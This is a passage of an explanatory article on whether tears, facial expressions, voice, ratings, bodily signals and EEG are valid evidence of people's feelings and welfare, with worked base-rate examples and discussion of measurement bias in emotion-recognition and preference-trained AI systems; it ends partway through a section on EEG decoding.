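# Emotional responses and stated preferences as evidence of what is good for people, and their use by AI systems

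## What are affect, preference and welfare, and what would make a signal valid?

People show what they feel and want when they smile, cry, tap a heart under a message, rate a film or pick one of two answers. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have long asked how far such signs reveal what is good for the person who gives them. The question now has practical importance for artificial intelligence (AI), because developers build systems that read these signs and act on them. Some of these systems perform emotion recognition, inferring a person's emotional state from face, voice, text, body or brain signals. Others, especially chatbots, learn from people's ratings and choices.

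A woman asks a chatbot about her father's illness and cries as she reads the reply. She may be distressed to learn that he is unlikely to recover, relieved that the symptom that frightened her is harmless, or grateful for a patient answer after a week in which nobody had time for her. Her laptop camera would record the same tears in each case.

Research on crying helps only a little in choosing among these. Barthelmäs, Kesberg and colleagues (2022), in *Five reasons to cry*, asked 298 German-speaking adults, most of them women, to describe the last time they cried. Overload, such as stress at work, accounted for 26% of the episodes, media such as films and books for 25%, loneliness for 21%, helplessness about things like illness and death for 13%, and closeness to others for 4%. Going by those figures, a guess of distress would be right more often than not. But someone who cries at words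 on a screen may belong in the media group, where the researchers expected happy tears as well as sad ones. Zickfeld and Grüning (2026), in *The Control-Arousal Signal (CAS) Model*, propose that people cry when their bodily activation rises suddenly while they feel they are losing control. By this account, anger and gratitude can both lead to tears. The model is new, and the evidence on activation is mostly correlational. If it is right, we can infer from the woman's tears that something overwhelmed her, but not what it was.

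The tears also don't show how she will feel afterwards. Gračanin, Bylsma and Vingerhoets (2014) reviewed the research in *Is crying a self-soothing behavior?* and found that the results depend heavily on method. In a study across 35 countries, most people remembered feeling better after their last cry. In a diary study, people reported a benefit from only about 30% of crying episodes. In laboratory studies using sad films, people who cried had a larger drop in mood than people who watched the same film without crying.

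Even if a system identified her feeling correctly, that would not show whether the reply was good for her. If the chatbot wrongly describes a dangerous symptom as harmless, and she feels relieved and puts off calling the hospital, the reply has hurt her and her father. An accurate prognosis might distress her, but it may also lead her to book a train and reach him in time.

### Affect, emotion and mood

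Affect is feeling in general, including moods, emotions, and the pleasant or unpleasant tone of experience, which is called valence. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers broadly agree that valence is what separates affective states from the rest of mental life, though they disagree about much else. Arousal is how activated or calm a person is, whatever the valence. In *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, Russell (2003) gave the name core affect to the simple state of feeling good or bad, energized or drained. Psychologists often draw it as a plane with valence on one axis and arousal on the other. Excitement and relaxation are both pleasant but differ greatly in arousal. Excitement and distress are both high in arousal, so a measure of arousal alone cannot distinguish them.

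An emotion, in the usual textbook sense, is a fairly immediate response to an event or thought, made up of a bodily change, a behaviour and a conscious feeling. A mood lasts longer and often has no obvious object. The 1980 edition of the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis compared emotions to weather and moods to climate. For Russell, core affect is a mood when a person doesn't attribute it to any cause, and an emotional episode begins when they do. He adds that people have no direct access to what actually caused the state. Users who are asked how a chatbot's reply made them feel may therefore credit or blame the chatbot for a mood they were already in.

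These definitions are disputed. Some researchers would reserve "emotion" for conscious experience, and others would drop the word from science. *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Stark and Hoey, 2021) points out that computer scientists sometimes treat affect and emotion as the same thing and understand emotion largely through outward signals such as facial expression, gait or skin conductivity. Defining emotion by such signals makes systems easier to build but harder to test, because a developer who defines sadness as a certain pattern of signals cannot discover that the pattern sometimes misidentifies sadness.

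### Preference and welfare

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another. A stated preference is one the person reports when asked, in a rating, a comparison or a hypothetical choice, and the procedure for asking is called elicitation. A revealed preference is one an observer infers from the person's actual choices. The woman states a preference when she marks the chatbot's reply as better than a leaflet from the clinic. She reveals one when she opens the chatbot again the next evening instead of ringing her sister.

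Preferences are distinct from feelings. People go to the dentist when staying on the sofa would be more pleasant, and they keep scrolling through videos that no longer give them much pleasure. Psychologists and economists distinguish decision utility, the weight an option carries in a person's choice, from experienced utility, the moment-by-moment pleasantness or unpleasantness of the experience.

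Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry describes it as what is "non-instrumentally or ultimately good for a person". This excludes things that are useful only as a means to something else. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) uses wealth as its stock example. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families and disagree about which is right.

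Hedonists hold that welfare consists in pleasant experience and the absence of unpleasant experience. On this view affect constitutes welfare, but one pleasant or painful minute is a very small sample of it. To judge whether the reply was good for the woman, a hedonist would want to compare how she feels over the following weeks and years with how she would have felt otherwise.

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. In standard versions, what they want only has to happen, and they do not need to feel satisfied or even know about it. If the woman wants the truth about her father and gets a soothing falsehood, her desire is unmet, however calm she feels.

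Objective list theorists hold that some things are good for a person regardless of the person's attitude toward them. Friendship and knowledge are common candidates. They would ask whether the reply left the woman better informed and closer to her family, and would not treat her approval as decisive.

On all these accounts, tears and a thumbs-up are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what one cares about. The accounts differ over how indirectly the proxies are connected to it.

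### From the event to the action

A system that responds to the woman's tears relies on a chain of inference linking an event, a feeling, an expression, a sensor reading, a label, a value judgement and an action. The inference can fail at any of these links.

Inferring a person's feelings from an event is hard because the same event produces different feelings in different circumstances. A tiger frightens a walker but delights a visitor separated from it by a fence. An AI system may also misidentify the event. A user who seems to be reacting to the system's reply may be reacting to a text message from her brother that arrived while the reply was on the screen.

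People sometimes hide emotions they feel or show emotions they do not. They hold back tears, particularly in front of people they do not know well, and they smile out of politeness. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some neurological disorders make people laugh or cry involuntarily without feeling the usual happiness or sadness.

The sensor also has to register the expression. Tears alone don't show that someone is crying, because onions and wind cause them too. Zickfeld and Grüning count an episode as crying only if several behaviours occur together, including tears, movements of the facial muscles and sounds such as sobbing. A camera pointed at a badly lit face may catch only one of these behaviours, or none.

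Labelling the reading is harder than it looks because it requires what *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes as a reverse inference. The system observes the expression and needs the probability of the emotion given that expression, written as p(emotion category | facial configuration). This is easily confused with the probability of the expression given the emotion, which can be very different. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 conversations distress the user and 200 move the user in a pleasant way. Users weep in half of the distressing conversations, a tenth of the moving ones, and no others. Distress is five times as likely to bring tears, yet 10 of the weeping users are distressed and 20 are moved, so a system that labels every tear "distress" is wrong two times out of three. The same thing happens whenever the less tearful feeling is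 much more common. Context can correct the inference. *Context Reconsidered* includes a close-up of Serena Williams's face after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open, and knowing about the victory changes the emotional meaning a viewer sees in it.

The next step is from the label to a value judgement, and better sensors do not help with it. A developer who scores "sad" as bad and "happy" as good has taken a position on welfare, probably without noticing. Under that scoring, an accurate prognosis that saddens a patient counts as a failure, and false reassurance that cheers them up counts as a success.

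The last step is choosing how to respond. A correct judgement that the woman is suffering, and that this is bad for her, is not enough to determine whether to soften the tone, suggest that she call someone, or continue with the facts she asked for.

Small errors compound along such a chain. If each of the six links holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six hold about 53% of the time.

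Many systems change their behaviour in response to people's reactions without first naming an emotion. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers have a language model write two or more answers to the same request, and people mark which is better. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments and score new answers by how much people would approve of them. Finally, they adjust the language model over many rounds so that its answers earn higher scores. The score is a narrow proxy for stated preference, because the people comparing answers are often paid raters who don't have the problem described in the request, and they usually decide soon after reading, before anyone could know how the advice turned out.

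### Reliability, validity and invariance

Psychologists have standard tests for whether a measure deserves trust. Reliability is the degree to which it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed: a user who rates her mood at 6 out of 10, and whose mood stays the same, should give about a 6 again ten minutes later. Where people do the measuring, reliability also requires that they agree with each other. Barthelmäs and colleagues checked this in a second sample of 720 people by having three raters sort each crying episode into one of their categories. They used a statistic called kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

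κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. The three raters reached 0.87, which is very high, though they knew the scheme well and one was the study's first author.

Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. A reliable measure can still lack validity. For example, a detector that treats every wet cheek as a sign of distress will give consistent results, but it will be wrong about people chopping onions. Researchers look for several kinds of evidence of validity. The measure should agree with other measures of the same thing, so a distress score from a camera should rise when users report distress. It should also separate distress from other states, so the score should rise less when users are tired or grateful. Finally,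 it should predict later outcomes, such as which users will feel worse next week.

In *Five reasons to cry*, raters and the people who had cried both classified the crying episodes, and their choices matched with a kappa of 0.78. The categories were associated with different unmet needs, loneliness with a lack of closeness and overload with a sense of not coping. They were also related to the criers' well-being, which many of them rated for the period since the episode. This is decent evidence that the scheme sorts the reasons for crying, but the raters worked from written descriptions of what had happened, so it is not evidence that a camera could do the sorting.

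The evidence is thinner for faces. Barrett and colleagues ask for reliability, specificity, generalizability and validity before anyone infers an emotion from a facial movement. They use "reliability" in a different sense, to mean how consistently people who feel a given emotion make a given face. They found that studies almost never address validity. Part of the difficulty is that there is no independent measure of a feeling to check against. Researchers mostly rely on asking people what they feel, and bodily reactions often do not match the answers cleanly. When a face score and a self-report disagree, it is not obvious which is wrong.

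Validity also depends on what the measure is used for. A thumbs-up may be an excellent measure of whether a user liked a reply but a poor measure of whether the reply helped, so a company that has validated it for the first purpose still needs separate evidence for the second.

Measurement invariance is the property that a measure means the same thing across people or groups. Crying probably lacks it as a measure of distress, so two crying spells a month may indicate different amounts of distress in a man and a woman. Women report crying more often than men, and Zickfeld and Grüning read the evidence as pointing less to biology than to social norms and differences in empathy and assertiveness. Illness also changes how crying relates to distress. People under ordinary stress tend to cry more, while clinical depression often goes with blunted emotional reactions and less crying. A system that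 counted tears as distress could therefore rate a severely depressed user as better off than someone having a hard month at work.

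## Can a face, a voice or a text show what someone feels?

Developers build most emotion-recognition systems by collecting pictures, recordings or messages, labeling each one with an emotion word, and training a model to predict the label for new material. How much we can learn about a person from these predictions depends on where the labels came from and how closely people's faces, voices and words reflect what they feel.

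### From a signal to an emotion word

Systems that read faces often build on the Facial Action Coding System, a numbered catalogue of visible facial movements that the psychologist Paul Ekman and his colleagues developed for human coders. Action unit 4, for example, is a lowered brow, and action unit 12 is raised lip corners. Barrett and colleagues note that coders need many weeks of training to identify the movements consistently. The catalogue describes only movements, so emotions have to be assigned separately. One widely used scheme classifies raised cheeks with raised lip corners (units 6 and 12) as happiness, and a scowl, made up of lowered brows, raised upper lids, tense lids and tight lips (units 4, 5, 7 and 23), as anger. Software automates this process by locating the face, estimating which movements are present and matching the pattern to an emotion. Many newer neural networks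 predict the emotion directly from the pixels, without first identifying movements.

Software can make mistakes even in detecting facial movements. For *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) had three human experts code the photographs. They could not use automatic coding because their certified coders found that the software got certain movements systematically wrong.

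Older voice systems cut a recording into short slices, measure pitch, loudness, speaking rate, pauses and the spread of energy across frequencies, and pass summaries of these measurements to a classifier. Newer ones learn their own features from the sound. A loud, fast, high-pitched voice suggests high arousal, but the speaker could be furious or delighted, so the system needs other information to tell whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant.

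The simplest text systems count words from a list, so they can count "not happy" as happy. Most current ones use a language model that reads the whole sentence and gives a probability for each emotion. For longer texts, the developer also has to decide how to combine the scores of many sentences. If a woman writes one glowing sentence about her husband (+0.8) and one bitter one (−0.8), her net score is 0, the same as for a neutral text, but the average strength of her sentences, ignoring sign, is 0.8. Kim (2026), in *Robust to Which Measure?*, analysed 351,734 accounts of relationships to test whether more complex stories are also more emotional. Kim first measured emotion by the size of the net score and found a correlation with complexity of −0.061. The correlation was 0.186 using average strength, and 0.220 using a version that gives extra weight to extreme sentences. All of the correlations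 are small, but whether they were positive or negative depended on how the sentence scores were combined.

Many general-purpose language models of 2025 and 2026 take in pictures, sound and text together. Developers convert patches of an image and slices of audio into the same kind of numerical input as words, and the model can then answer questions such as "How does this person seem to feel?" It may need no special training on emotions, since it can draw on the captions, stories and conversations it learned from. It can also use the hospital bed in the background or the words the person is saying, which gives it an advantage over a face classifier, which uses neither. But much of what such a model has learned about faces comes from people describing how other people seemed to them.

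### What the labels record

In most training sets built for the purpose, too, the emotion word usually records what an observer thought on seeing the picture, and nobody asked the person in it what they felt. For instance, in *What the Face Displays*, Cowen and Keltner (2019) had 1,794 people judge 1,500 photographs of faces and bodies, and concluded that such expressions can reliably signal at least 28 categories of emotion. This is good evidence that observers draw fine distinctions and agree about them, but much weaker evidence that the people photographed felt those emotions.

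According to the 2026 review *From seeing to showing*, psychologists have studied how people perceive expressions more than how they produce them, partly because Ekman's theory dominated the field for decades. Ekman held that happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust and surprise each have an expression that people everywhere recognize. Barrett and colleagues advise readers of this literature to take "accuracy" to mean "agreement" and "emotion recognition" to mean "emotion inference", and this advice also applies to AI benchmarks.

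A high benchmark score doesn't show that a model can tell what people feel if the benchmark's labels come from observers. Suppose a model reproduces the observers' labels for 90% of faces, and those labels match what the people felt for 50%. The model differs from the observers on only 10% of faces, so it matches the feelings for between 40% and 60% of all faces, depending on whether those differences make it less or more accurate. With a benchmark score of 100%, it would match the feelings for exactly 50%. Finding out whether the labels match the feelings for 50% or 80% of the faces would require asking the people in the pictures, and pictures gathered from the internet provide no way to contact them.

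A high score shows that a model will label a face much as its raters would. That may be enough for a film studio that wants to know how an audience will read an actor's expression, but it is not enough for a company that wants to know whether its customers are angry.

Some data sets use people who pose an emotion on request, so the label records the emotion they were asked to show, not necessarily one they felt. Barrett and colleagues found that posed faces resemble the textbook expressions much more closely than the faces people make spontaneously during emotional events. A model that does well on posed faces may therefore do badly on faces in webcam video.

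Self-reports offer a different check. In a 2025 experiment on video calls between pairs of people, *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, the speakers reported the most anger in the condition designed to make them angry, the most sadness in the sad condition and the most joy in the joyful one. But their facial anger and facial sadness did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Facial joy was lower in the sad condition than in the other two, but did not differ significantly between the joyful and angry conditions. A system that relied on the speakers' faces could easily have missed that some of them were angry. This is one experiment, and self-reports have faults of their own, but agreement with outside observers cannot replace this kind of test.

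### Four criteria for reading a face

Barrett and colleagues use four criteria to judge whether a facial expression, such as a scowl, shows an emotion, such as anger. A scowl is a *reliable* sign of anger if people usually scowl when they are angry, so that p(scowl | anger) is high. It is *specific* if people rarely scowl when they are not angry, so that p(scowl | no anger) is low. It *generalizes* if both hold across situations, methods and populations. It is *valid* if the people whom researchers count as angry really are angry. Like Le Mau and colleagues, Barrett and colleagues adapt a convention from earlier work and rate reliability as weak between 20% and 39%, moderate from 40% and strong from 70%.

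Studies have found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not reliably. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 produced the full smile that raises the cheeks as well as the lip corners, which many psychologists regarded as the mark of authentic happiness. All eight smiles in the smaller study came while the fighter was interacting with someone. Having an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' own reports of how happy they were.

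Specificity is harder to judge, because most studies don't report how often the supposed expression appears without the emotion. The full smile is one known failure, because people can produce it on purpose and often use it to show friendliness or submission.

The evidence on generalizability has a large gap. In 2019, Barrett and colleagues could not find a single study that had systematically measured the spontaneous facial movements of people in small, remote societies during emotional events. Ekman had photographed the Fore people of Papua New Guinea in the 1960s and assigned emotions to their faces based on what he knew of the situation. When other researchers later showed these photographs to Trobriand Islanders, who also live in Papua New Guinea, the islanders chose Ekman's labels no more often than chance. They also read the wide-eyed gasping face, the textbook sign of fear, as a threat.

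The problem of validity is clearest with babies, who can't report what they feel. In a 1983 experiment, researchers gave infants a cookie, then took it away but left it in view. The infants scowled, and the researchers called this anger, though nothing in the experiment established that the babies were angry. Years later, one of the researchers and his team concluded that the facial movements accompanied distress and unpleasantness in general.

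Barrett has a stake in this debate because she argues that people construct emotions from concepts they learn in their culture, which leads her to expect a lot of variation. But her co-authors came from several theoretical traditions, and the gaps in the evidence do not depend on her theory.

### How often do angry people scowl?

Barrett's best-known figure, for how often people scowl when angry, varies between sources. She puts it at "approximately 25% of the time" in *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, the Association for Psychological Science's press release for the 2019 review, and at about 35% in *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, an opinion article in Scientific American. Le Mau, Barrett and colleagues put it at approximately 30%, citing the 2019 review.

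The figures seem to come from successive meta-analyses of studies of faces and emotions by the psychologists Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols. The 2019 review drew on a version covering 47 studies and 3,599 people, in which the predicted facial movements appeared in 19% of emotional episodes on average, with a range of 15% to 25% across the six emotions. Barrett's 25% for anger would be at the top of that range. Le Mau and colleagues cite a larger version, with 76 studies and 4,487 people, in which the average was 22%. The 35% probably comes from a later count for anger, though the article credits it only to "meta-analyses".

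The wording matters more than the ten-point difference. In *Scientific American*, Barrett writes that angry people scowl "or make some of the facial movements for a scowl" 35% of the time. The 2019 review has a similar qualification in the note to one of its charts, which counts studies of any single movement from the predicted face, so someone who only lowers their brows can count as scowling. Complete expressions scored even lower, according to the note. Retellings tend to drop the qualification. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*, for example, says only that people in the United States scowl when angry about 35% of the time.

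The published meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found that the full predicted expression appeared in about one in eight emotional episodes (an average co-occurrence of .13 across the six emotions). Including partial expressions raised the proportion to just under one in four (.23).

### One set of numbers, two conclusions

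Durán and Fernández-Dols also pooled studies that measured how strongly people felt an emotion and how strongly they showed the predicted expression. The average correlation was .30. They concluded that the six emotions "do not reliably co-occur with their predicted facial signal".

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, accept Durán and Fernández-Dols's numbers but draw the opposite conclusion. They point out that the association between emotions and the predicted facial signals is up to one and a half times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology, and stronger than 76% of the pooled effects that earlier meta-analyses found in personality and social psychology. They also object that Durán and Fernández-Dols left studies of amusement out of their main analysis of happiness and excluded designs that follow the same person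 through different states. Witkower and colleagues expect the association would be stronger with these included.

Much of the disagreement is about what "reliably" means. Witkower and colleagues call a link reliable if it appears consistently across studies and is large by the field's standards. A correlation of .30 easily qualifies, and it would be very surprising for researchers to keep finding it if faces had nothing to do with feelings. Durán and Fernández-Dols judge the link against the theory being tested, which holds that each basic emotion produces its own facial signal. A signal that is missing in 87% of cases fits that theory poorly, even if the correlation is large compared with other findings in social psychology.

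A third concern for someone building an AI system is how much one person's face reveals about what that person feels. A correlation of .30 means that differences in expression account for about 9% of the differences in reported feeling (.30 squared). If both follow a bell curve, a person whose expression is stronger than the median will also have a stronger feeling than the median about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That could be useful to an advertiser averaging over thousands of viewers, but it would be of little use to a system deciding whether one particular user is upset.

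Developers seem to pay too little attention to the objection about excluded designs. People's faces differ at rest, and some people are more expressive than others, so a system that knows how a user normally looks might do better than one that compares the user with strangers. The meta-analysis left out the studies that bear most directly on this.

The pooled average is only part of Durán and Fernández-Dols's case. They also found that results differed between samples, as we would expect if facial expressions depend on the circumstances as well as the emotion. The average was highest for disgust and lowest for surprise, so a single figure for all emotions hides these differences.

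### What a scowl tells an observer

All these figures are estimates of how likely people are to make a certain face when they feel a certain emotion. An AI system needs to know how likely someone who makes that face is to feel the emotion. As with tears and distress, that depends heavily on how common the emotion is.

Suppose that people scowl in 30% of their angry moments and 10% of their other moments, and that 5% of all moments are angry. Out of 1,000 moments, 50 are angry, and 15 of these bring a scowl. The other 950 bring 95 scowls. An observer therefore sees 110 scowls, of which 15 come from anger:

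p(anger | scowl) = (0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.14

A scowl raises the chance that a person is angry from 5% to 14%, but the person is still most likely not angry. Not scowling is hardly informative, since it lowers the chance only to about 4%.

The 5% is realistic. *The Role of Co-occurring Emotions and Personality Traits in Anger Expression*, a two-week study of daily life, found that people reported at least some anger on 6.19% of the occasions when researchers asked. Putting that figure into the formula gives about 17% instead of 14%. Most of this anger was slight, and it rarely occurred without other emotions. People also reported some sadness in 59% of the angry episodes and some happiness in 46%. A system that must choose one emotion per face would get many of these episodes partly wrong whichever label it picked.

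The best evidence here for the other two numbers comes from the actors. Le Mau and colleagues used 604 photographs from two books in which professional actors perform short scenarios, such as a biker who comes out of a bar as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. One group of 839 people rated the scenarios without seeing the faces, and the researchers used these ratings to assign each scenario to one of 13 emotions. The actors scowled in about 30% of the poses for anger, but half of all scowls were in poses for scenarios that were not about anger. With 128 scenarios about anger and 476 about other emotions, these figures imply that the actors scowled in roughly 8% of the other poses, close to the 10% in the example.

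Of the 13 emotions, only fear, happiness and surprise had faces that were both moderately reliable and moderately specific. Faces in the intense scenarios were no more reliable, and they were less specific. On average, 77% of the matching faces in intense scenarios belonged to another emotion, compared with 58% overall. The intense scenarios may have evoked several emotions at once. The photographs show skilled actors performing for a camera, so they are direct evidence of how actors portray anger and only indirect evidence of what angry people do. But actors want an audience to understand them, so they should, if anything, be more likely to make the recognizable face.

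People judging these pictures generally relied more on context than on the face. Le Mau and colleagues had one group rate the faces alone and another rate each face together with its scenario. Ratings of the scenario alone predicted the combined ratings better (a median correlation of .84) than ratings of the face alone did (.66). The face still contributed, and for anger it contributed at least as much as the scenario.

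The formula shows why context matters so much. On a complaints line where half the callers are angry, the same scowl would mean anger 75% of the time. Benchmark results can mislead for this reason, because a test set in which half the faces are angry resembles the complaints line and not an ordinary working day. Plain accuracy can mislead in the other direction. In the example, a system that reports anger whenever it sees a scowl is correct for 870 of 1,000 moments, while a useless system that never reports anger is correct for 950.

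None of this rules out a facial sign that is rare but trustworthy. Imagined figures show how much depends on how often the sign appears without the feeling. If people were angry in 5% of moments and showed a full textbook scowl in 13% of those, 58% of full scowls would occur during anger if the scowl also appeared in 0.5% of other moments, but only 12% would if it appeared in 5% of them. Neither side in the dispute over co-occurrence can say which case is closer to the truth, because so few studies report how often the face appears without the feeling.

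### The case for richer signals

In a commentary published alongside the 2019 review, Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner, who defend facial expression as evidence of emotion, agreed that faces do not map one-to-one onto six emotions. According to the Association for Psychological Science, they proposed measuring the voice, body and head movements together with the face to capture expressions such as an embarrassed smile.

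Cowen and colleagues (2021; abstract quoted in Bownds, 2020) then produced the most impressive evidence on this side. They used neural networks to look for 16 types of facial expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each type had its own pattern of association with contexts such as weddings, fireworks and sporting competitions, and these associations were 70% preserved across 12 regions of the world. The 70% measures how similar the patterns were between regions, not how often the networks classified faces correctly.

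In *Scientific American*, Barrett objects that the human raters who trained the system could choose only emotion words like "angry", never physical descriptions like "scowling", and that nobody could confirm what the people in the videos felt. She is right about the labels, but her objection does not explain why the same types of facial movement appeared in the same types of situation on different continents. That would not happen if people moved their faces arbitrarily, so faces evidently carry information about what is happening to people. How much they reveal about feeling is less clear, since a wedding guest may smile because she is happy or because guests are supposed to smile.

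Evolutionary researchers have also stopped assuming that every emotion must show. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, published in 2026, argues that people display an emotion when displaying it helped their ancestors more than it harmed them. Fear of a dangerous animal, for example, is worth showing to one's children. Jealousy, envy, regret and schadenfreude appear to have no distinctive facial expression, while pride and shame show in the body. On this account, even a system that identified every facial expression correctly would miss some emotions.

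Adding the voice or the words should help when they give information that the face doesn't. If an angry customer scowls, raises her voice and writes "this is the third time", these are three partly separate pieces of evidence that she is angry. The gain is smaller if the signs share a cause other than anger, such as a bad connection that makes her squint and shout. Barrett doubts that the emotional meaning of a tone of voice is any more fixed than that of a face. The combined system also needs testing against what people say they felt, since training it on observers' labels would only make it better at agreeing with observers.

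### When the same face gets different scores

Some businesses already use emotion recognition on their workers, although these questions are unsettled. According to The Decoder, which summarizes a feature in *The Atlantic*, MetLife monitors the pitch and tone of its call-centre agents, and Burger King is piloting a headset chatbot that rates employees' friendliness. The European Union bans most emotion recognition at work, but elsewhere such scores can affect someone's job. When they do, errors that affect one group of workers more than others are a form of discrimination.

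Lauren Rhue's study of NBA players is the best-known evidence that emotion-recognition software can score people differently by race. According to The Decoder, the software rated Black players as angrier than their white teammates, in some cases even when the Black players were smiling. The players' expressions can hardly account for those cases. The anger score therefore lacked measurement invariance, meaning that it did not measure anger the same way in Black and white players.

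Such a bias could come from observers' labels. If the raters of a training set tend to see anger in Black men's faces, a model that reproduces their judgements will do the same, and it will score better on the benchmark as a result. A training set with few Black faces could also cause problems, since the model would have less to learn from. Adding pictures of Black faces would help with that shortage, but if the raters are biased, more pictures with the same kind of labels would reinforce the model's bias.

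Even a modest difference in false-alarm rates can harm one group more than another. For example, two groups of employees might each be angry in 5% of moments, and software might detect that anger 30% of the time in both groups, but raise false alarms in 10% of the first group's calm moments and 20% of the second's. An alarm would then be correct 14% of the time for the first group and 7% for the second, and calm members of the second group would be falsely accused twice as often. A single accuracy figure for the whole workforce would hide this difference. To find it, the employer would have to compare the software's scores with the employees' own reports, separately for each group.

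## Do bodily and brain signals measure feeling or preference better?

People can keep a straight face in front of a manager, but they can't easily stop their palms from sweating or their hearts from speeding up. Sensors on the skin, chest or scalp may therefore detect feelings that people hide. Their usefulness depends on the signal, because several signals rise mainly with arousal (how worked up someone is). To detect whether someone likes what is happening, a system has to measure valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is).

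### What each signal follows

Skin conductance is how easily a small electric current passes across the skin, usually on the fingers or palm, and sweat increases it. The nerves that control the sweat glands belong to the branch of the nervous system that prepares the body for action, so conductance tends to rise with arousal, whether the feeling is pleasant or not. In a 1969 experiment included in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis of bodily responses to emotion, bursts of skin conductance increased almost equally when the experimenter made people happy (an effect of .25, where 0 means no change from rest) or sad (.24). They fell slightly in a neutral condition (−.09). The experiment had only 18 people per condition, but it shows why a skin conductance sensor might detect that a film gripped a viewer but not whether she enjoyed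 it.

Heart rate is harder to interpret, because one set of nerves speeds the heart up and another slows it down, and standing up, talking and drinking coffee all affect it. In a 1983 experiment by Ekman and two colleagues, heart rate rose more in anger (.25) than in happiness, but it rose by the same amount in happiness and sadness (.09). Heart rate variability is the variation in the time between one beat and the next. Makers of wearable devices often present low variability as a sign of stress, but variability also changes with breathing, fitness and age. There is little evidence linking it to particular emotions. Siegel and colleagues found 18 usable studies, compared with 110 for heart rate.

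Of the signals from outside the brain covered here, the activity of two facial muscles is the best candidate for measuring valence. Electrodes on the cheek record the muscle that pulls up the corners of the mouth, and electrodes above the eye record the one that draws the brows together. Both can detect contractions too faint to see. Siegel and colleagues left these recordings out of their analysis because researchers generally take the two muscles to follow pleasantness and unpleasantness, not specific emotions. But a polite smile contracts the same cheek muscle as a happy one, and people knit their brows over a difficult paragraph as well as an upsetting one.

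Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp from the combined activity of very many brain cells. Its timing is precise, but it shows only roughly where the activity comes from. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) locates activity much more precisely, but it tracks changes in blood oxygen, which lag a few seconds behind brain activity, and the person has to lie still in a scanner. Neither method gives a single reading that rises with arousal or valence. Researchers usually train a model, called a decoder, to predict a label from the recording, and what the decoder measures depends on the label they choose.

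### Do emotions have bodily fingerprints?

Siegel and colleagues tested whether each emotion has its own bodily pattern, as the traditional theory of basic emotions predicts. They analyzed 202 laboratory experiments, published between 1950 and 2013, in which researchers induced an emotion in healthy adults and compared measures such as heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and skin conductance with a resting baseline. The experiments provided 739 effects, covering anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and a neutral state. For each emotion, Siegel and colleagues estimated the average change in each measure and how much that change differed between studies. They also tested whether a classifier could tell the emotions apart using several measures at once.

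The body clearly responds to emotion, since 59.4% of the averages showed an increase. But the pattern of increases did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Results for each emotion also varied a lot between studies. For 54% of the averages, sampling error did not explain a moderate to substantial share of the variation. Heart rate fell in one anger study (−.17) and rose steeply in another (.62). Differences in method, such as using films or asking people to imagine a scene, explained little of this variation.

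The psychologist Robert Levenson, who defends the idea that each emotion has its own bodily pattern, has argued that laboratory procedures may be too mild to produce the full pattern that would appear in real life. Sylvia Kreibig reviewed 134 studies in 2010 and concluded that there was strong evidence for distinct patterns. Siegel and colleagues object that she reported the most common response for each emotion without giving larger studies more weight. Barrett, a senior author of their meta-analysis, has a theory that predicts bodily responses will vary within each emotion.

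The analysis has another weakness that could have hidden a real fingerprint. Siegel and colleagues usually classified each experiment by the emotion it was meant to induce. If an experimenter harassed people to make them angry and some became mostly anxious instead, their heart rates still went into the anger average. This could blur the differences between emotions, though it seems unlikely to account for all of the overlap.

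The biggest concern for developers of wearable devices should be that the bodily patterns that distinguish emotions transfer poorly between experiments. Two research groups used the same music and films to induce emotions, and each found a combination of bodily measures that distinguished the emotions in its own experiment, but the two combinations didn't match. A classifier can therefore be accurate on the data set used to develop it but work poorly on others.

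Siegel and colleagues tested emotion categories and left pleasantness and arousal for a separate analysis, so their results don't count against skin conductance as a measure of arousal.

### Decoding satisfaction from EEG

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to decode from brain signals only whether a person was satisfied with an AI-generated image, not which emotion the person felt. They hope to help people who cannot easily speak or type, such as those with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually takes away control of the muscles.

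Ten healthy volunteers, with an average age of 21.5, each completed 130 trials wearing a 64-electrode EEG cap. In each trial they read a text prompt for five seconds, saw the prompt together with an image for three seconds, and pressed a button for "Satisfied" or "Unsatisfied". They then rated the same image again. A decoder predicted each button press from two seconds of EEG ending 0.3 seconds before the press. The best version, a network other researchers had already trained on a large collection of EEG recordings, was right 80.68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A much simpler classifier reached 77.85%.

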